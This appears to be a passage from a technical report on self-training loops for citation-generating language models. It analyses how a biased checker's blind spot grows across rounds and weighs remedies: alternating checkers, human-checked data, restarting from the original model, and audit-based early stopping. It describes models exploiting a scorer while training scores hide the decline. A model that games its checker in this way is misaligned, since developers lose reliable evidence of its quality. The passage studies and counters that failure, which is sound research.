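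The judge stayed the same throughout, so if it misreads every criterion in a similar way, removing some of them won't correct the misreading. Dropout can also do little in a citation loop that applies only one criterion, whether the passage supports the statement. The results provide no evidence that dropout improves citations either, because the reference judge passed less than 1% of the criteria that required citations, with or without dropout.

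A citation loop could instead alternate between two checkers. The growth factor over two rounds is then the product of the two checkers' factors. If the training checker from the worked example alternates with one that accepts 85% of good statements and 20% of those in the first checker's blind spot, the ratio of blind-spot to good statements falls by about three quarters over two rounds. If the second checker accepts 80% of the blind-spot statements, the ratio still rises by 6%. The loop could also keep only statements that both checkers accept. This applies the same product in every round if their verdicts are independent within each class, but it rejects more good statements.

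Adding checkers with similar training may achieve little. When Wolf and colleagues averaged the scorers from all rounds, this did not work significantly better than using the latest scorer alone, although combinations of larger scorers did better.

### Adding human-checked data

Developers can add human-checked statements to each round's training data. These examples have to offset the faulty ones that the checker lets through.

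Suppose they make up a share $h$ of the training data and all have full support. Once the detectably bad statements are gone, the blind spot's share shrinks in every round if

$$h > 1 - \frac{a_G}{a_B}$$

In the worked example, this threshold is about 11%. With human-checked data at 10%, 80% of the model's statements have full support after ten rounds, compared with 51% without it. The blind spot eventually settles at 10%. The checker is as biased as before, but the human examples offset most of the bias's effect.

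This calculation assumes that the model copies its training mix exactly and that the human examples teach the right habit. Examples without any conditions would do little to teach a model to keep an age limit. The most useful examples are probably statements that the checker wrongly accepted, each paired with a corrected version for preference training. Artificial errors may be a poor substitute. When Chuang and colleagues trained a model to prefer its original citations over randomly shifted ones, F1 on one set of questions fell from 64.1% to 41.6%. They attribute the drop to the shifts being unlike the model's natural mistakes. A3's deliberately damaged citations, however, raised citation recall, so the type of damage seems to matter.

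### Staying close to the start and stopping early

A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits drift, as the anchor in *NOVA* does. It can also prevent real improvement, as the stronger penalty did in the summarisation experiment by Roit and colleagues.

Another option is to restart each round from the original model. This was the most reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, where a model that continued from its previous version could not recover after exploiting the scorer. But each restarted model in that experiment learned from a newly trained scorer. In a loop like START, the accepted answers come from the latest model and already contain its faults, so training the original model on them would bring many of those faults back.

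Stopping training in time may be the most effective of these measures. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, the model trained on the fixed rubric reached almost the same peak as the one trained with dropout. Stopping at that peak would have prevented a loss of about 21 points by step 600, while dropout prevented a loss of about 7. But stopping in time requires a reference judge, because the training judge's score did not reveal the decline.

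The pass rate, which CaLF uses to decide when to stop, is a poor signal because it can keep rising after full support has peaked. An audit score is better, but waiting for it to fall is impractical. In the worked example, detecting the third-round drop from 71.9% to 70.0% would require auditing about 9,000 statements from each model.

A more practical rule is to stop when the audit no longer shows a clear gain. An audit of 900 statements per round can reliably detect a change of about six points, so it would confirm the 20-point gain in the first round but probably not the 1.7-point gain in the second. Developers who then kept the model from the first round would miss that small gain but avoid the later decline.

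Using the audit to choose when to stop makes the chosen model's score slightly too favourable. Testing that model on a final set of unused questions would correct for this.
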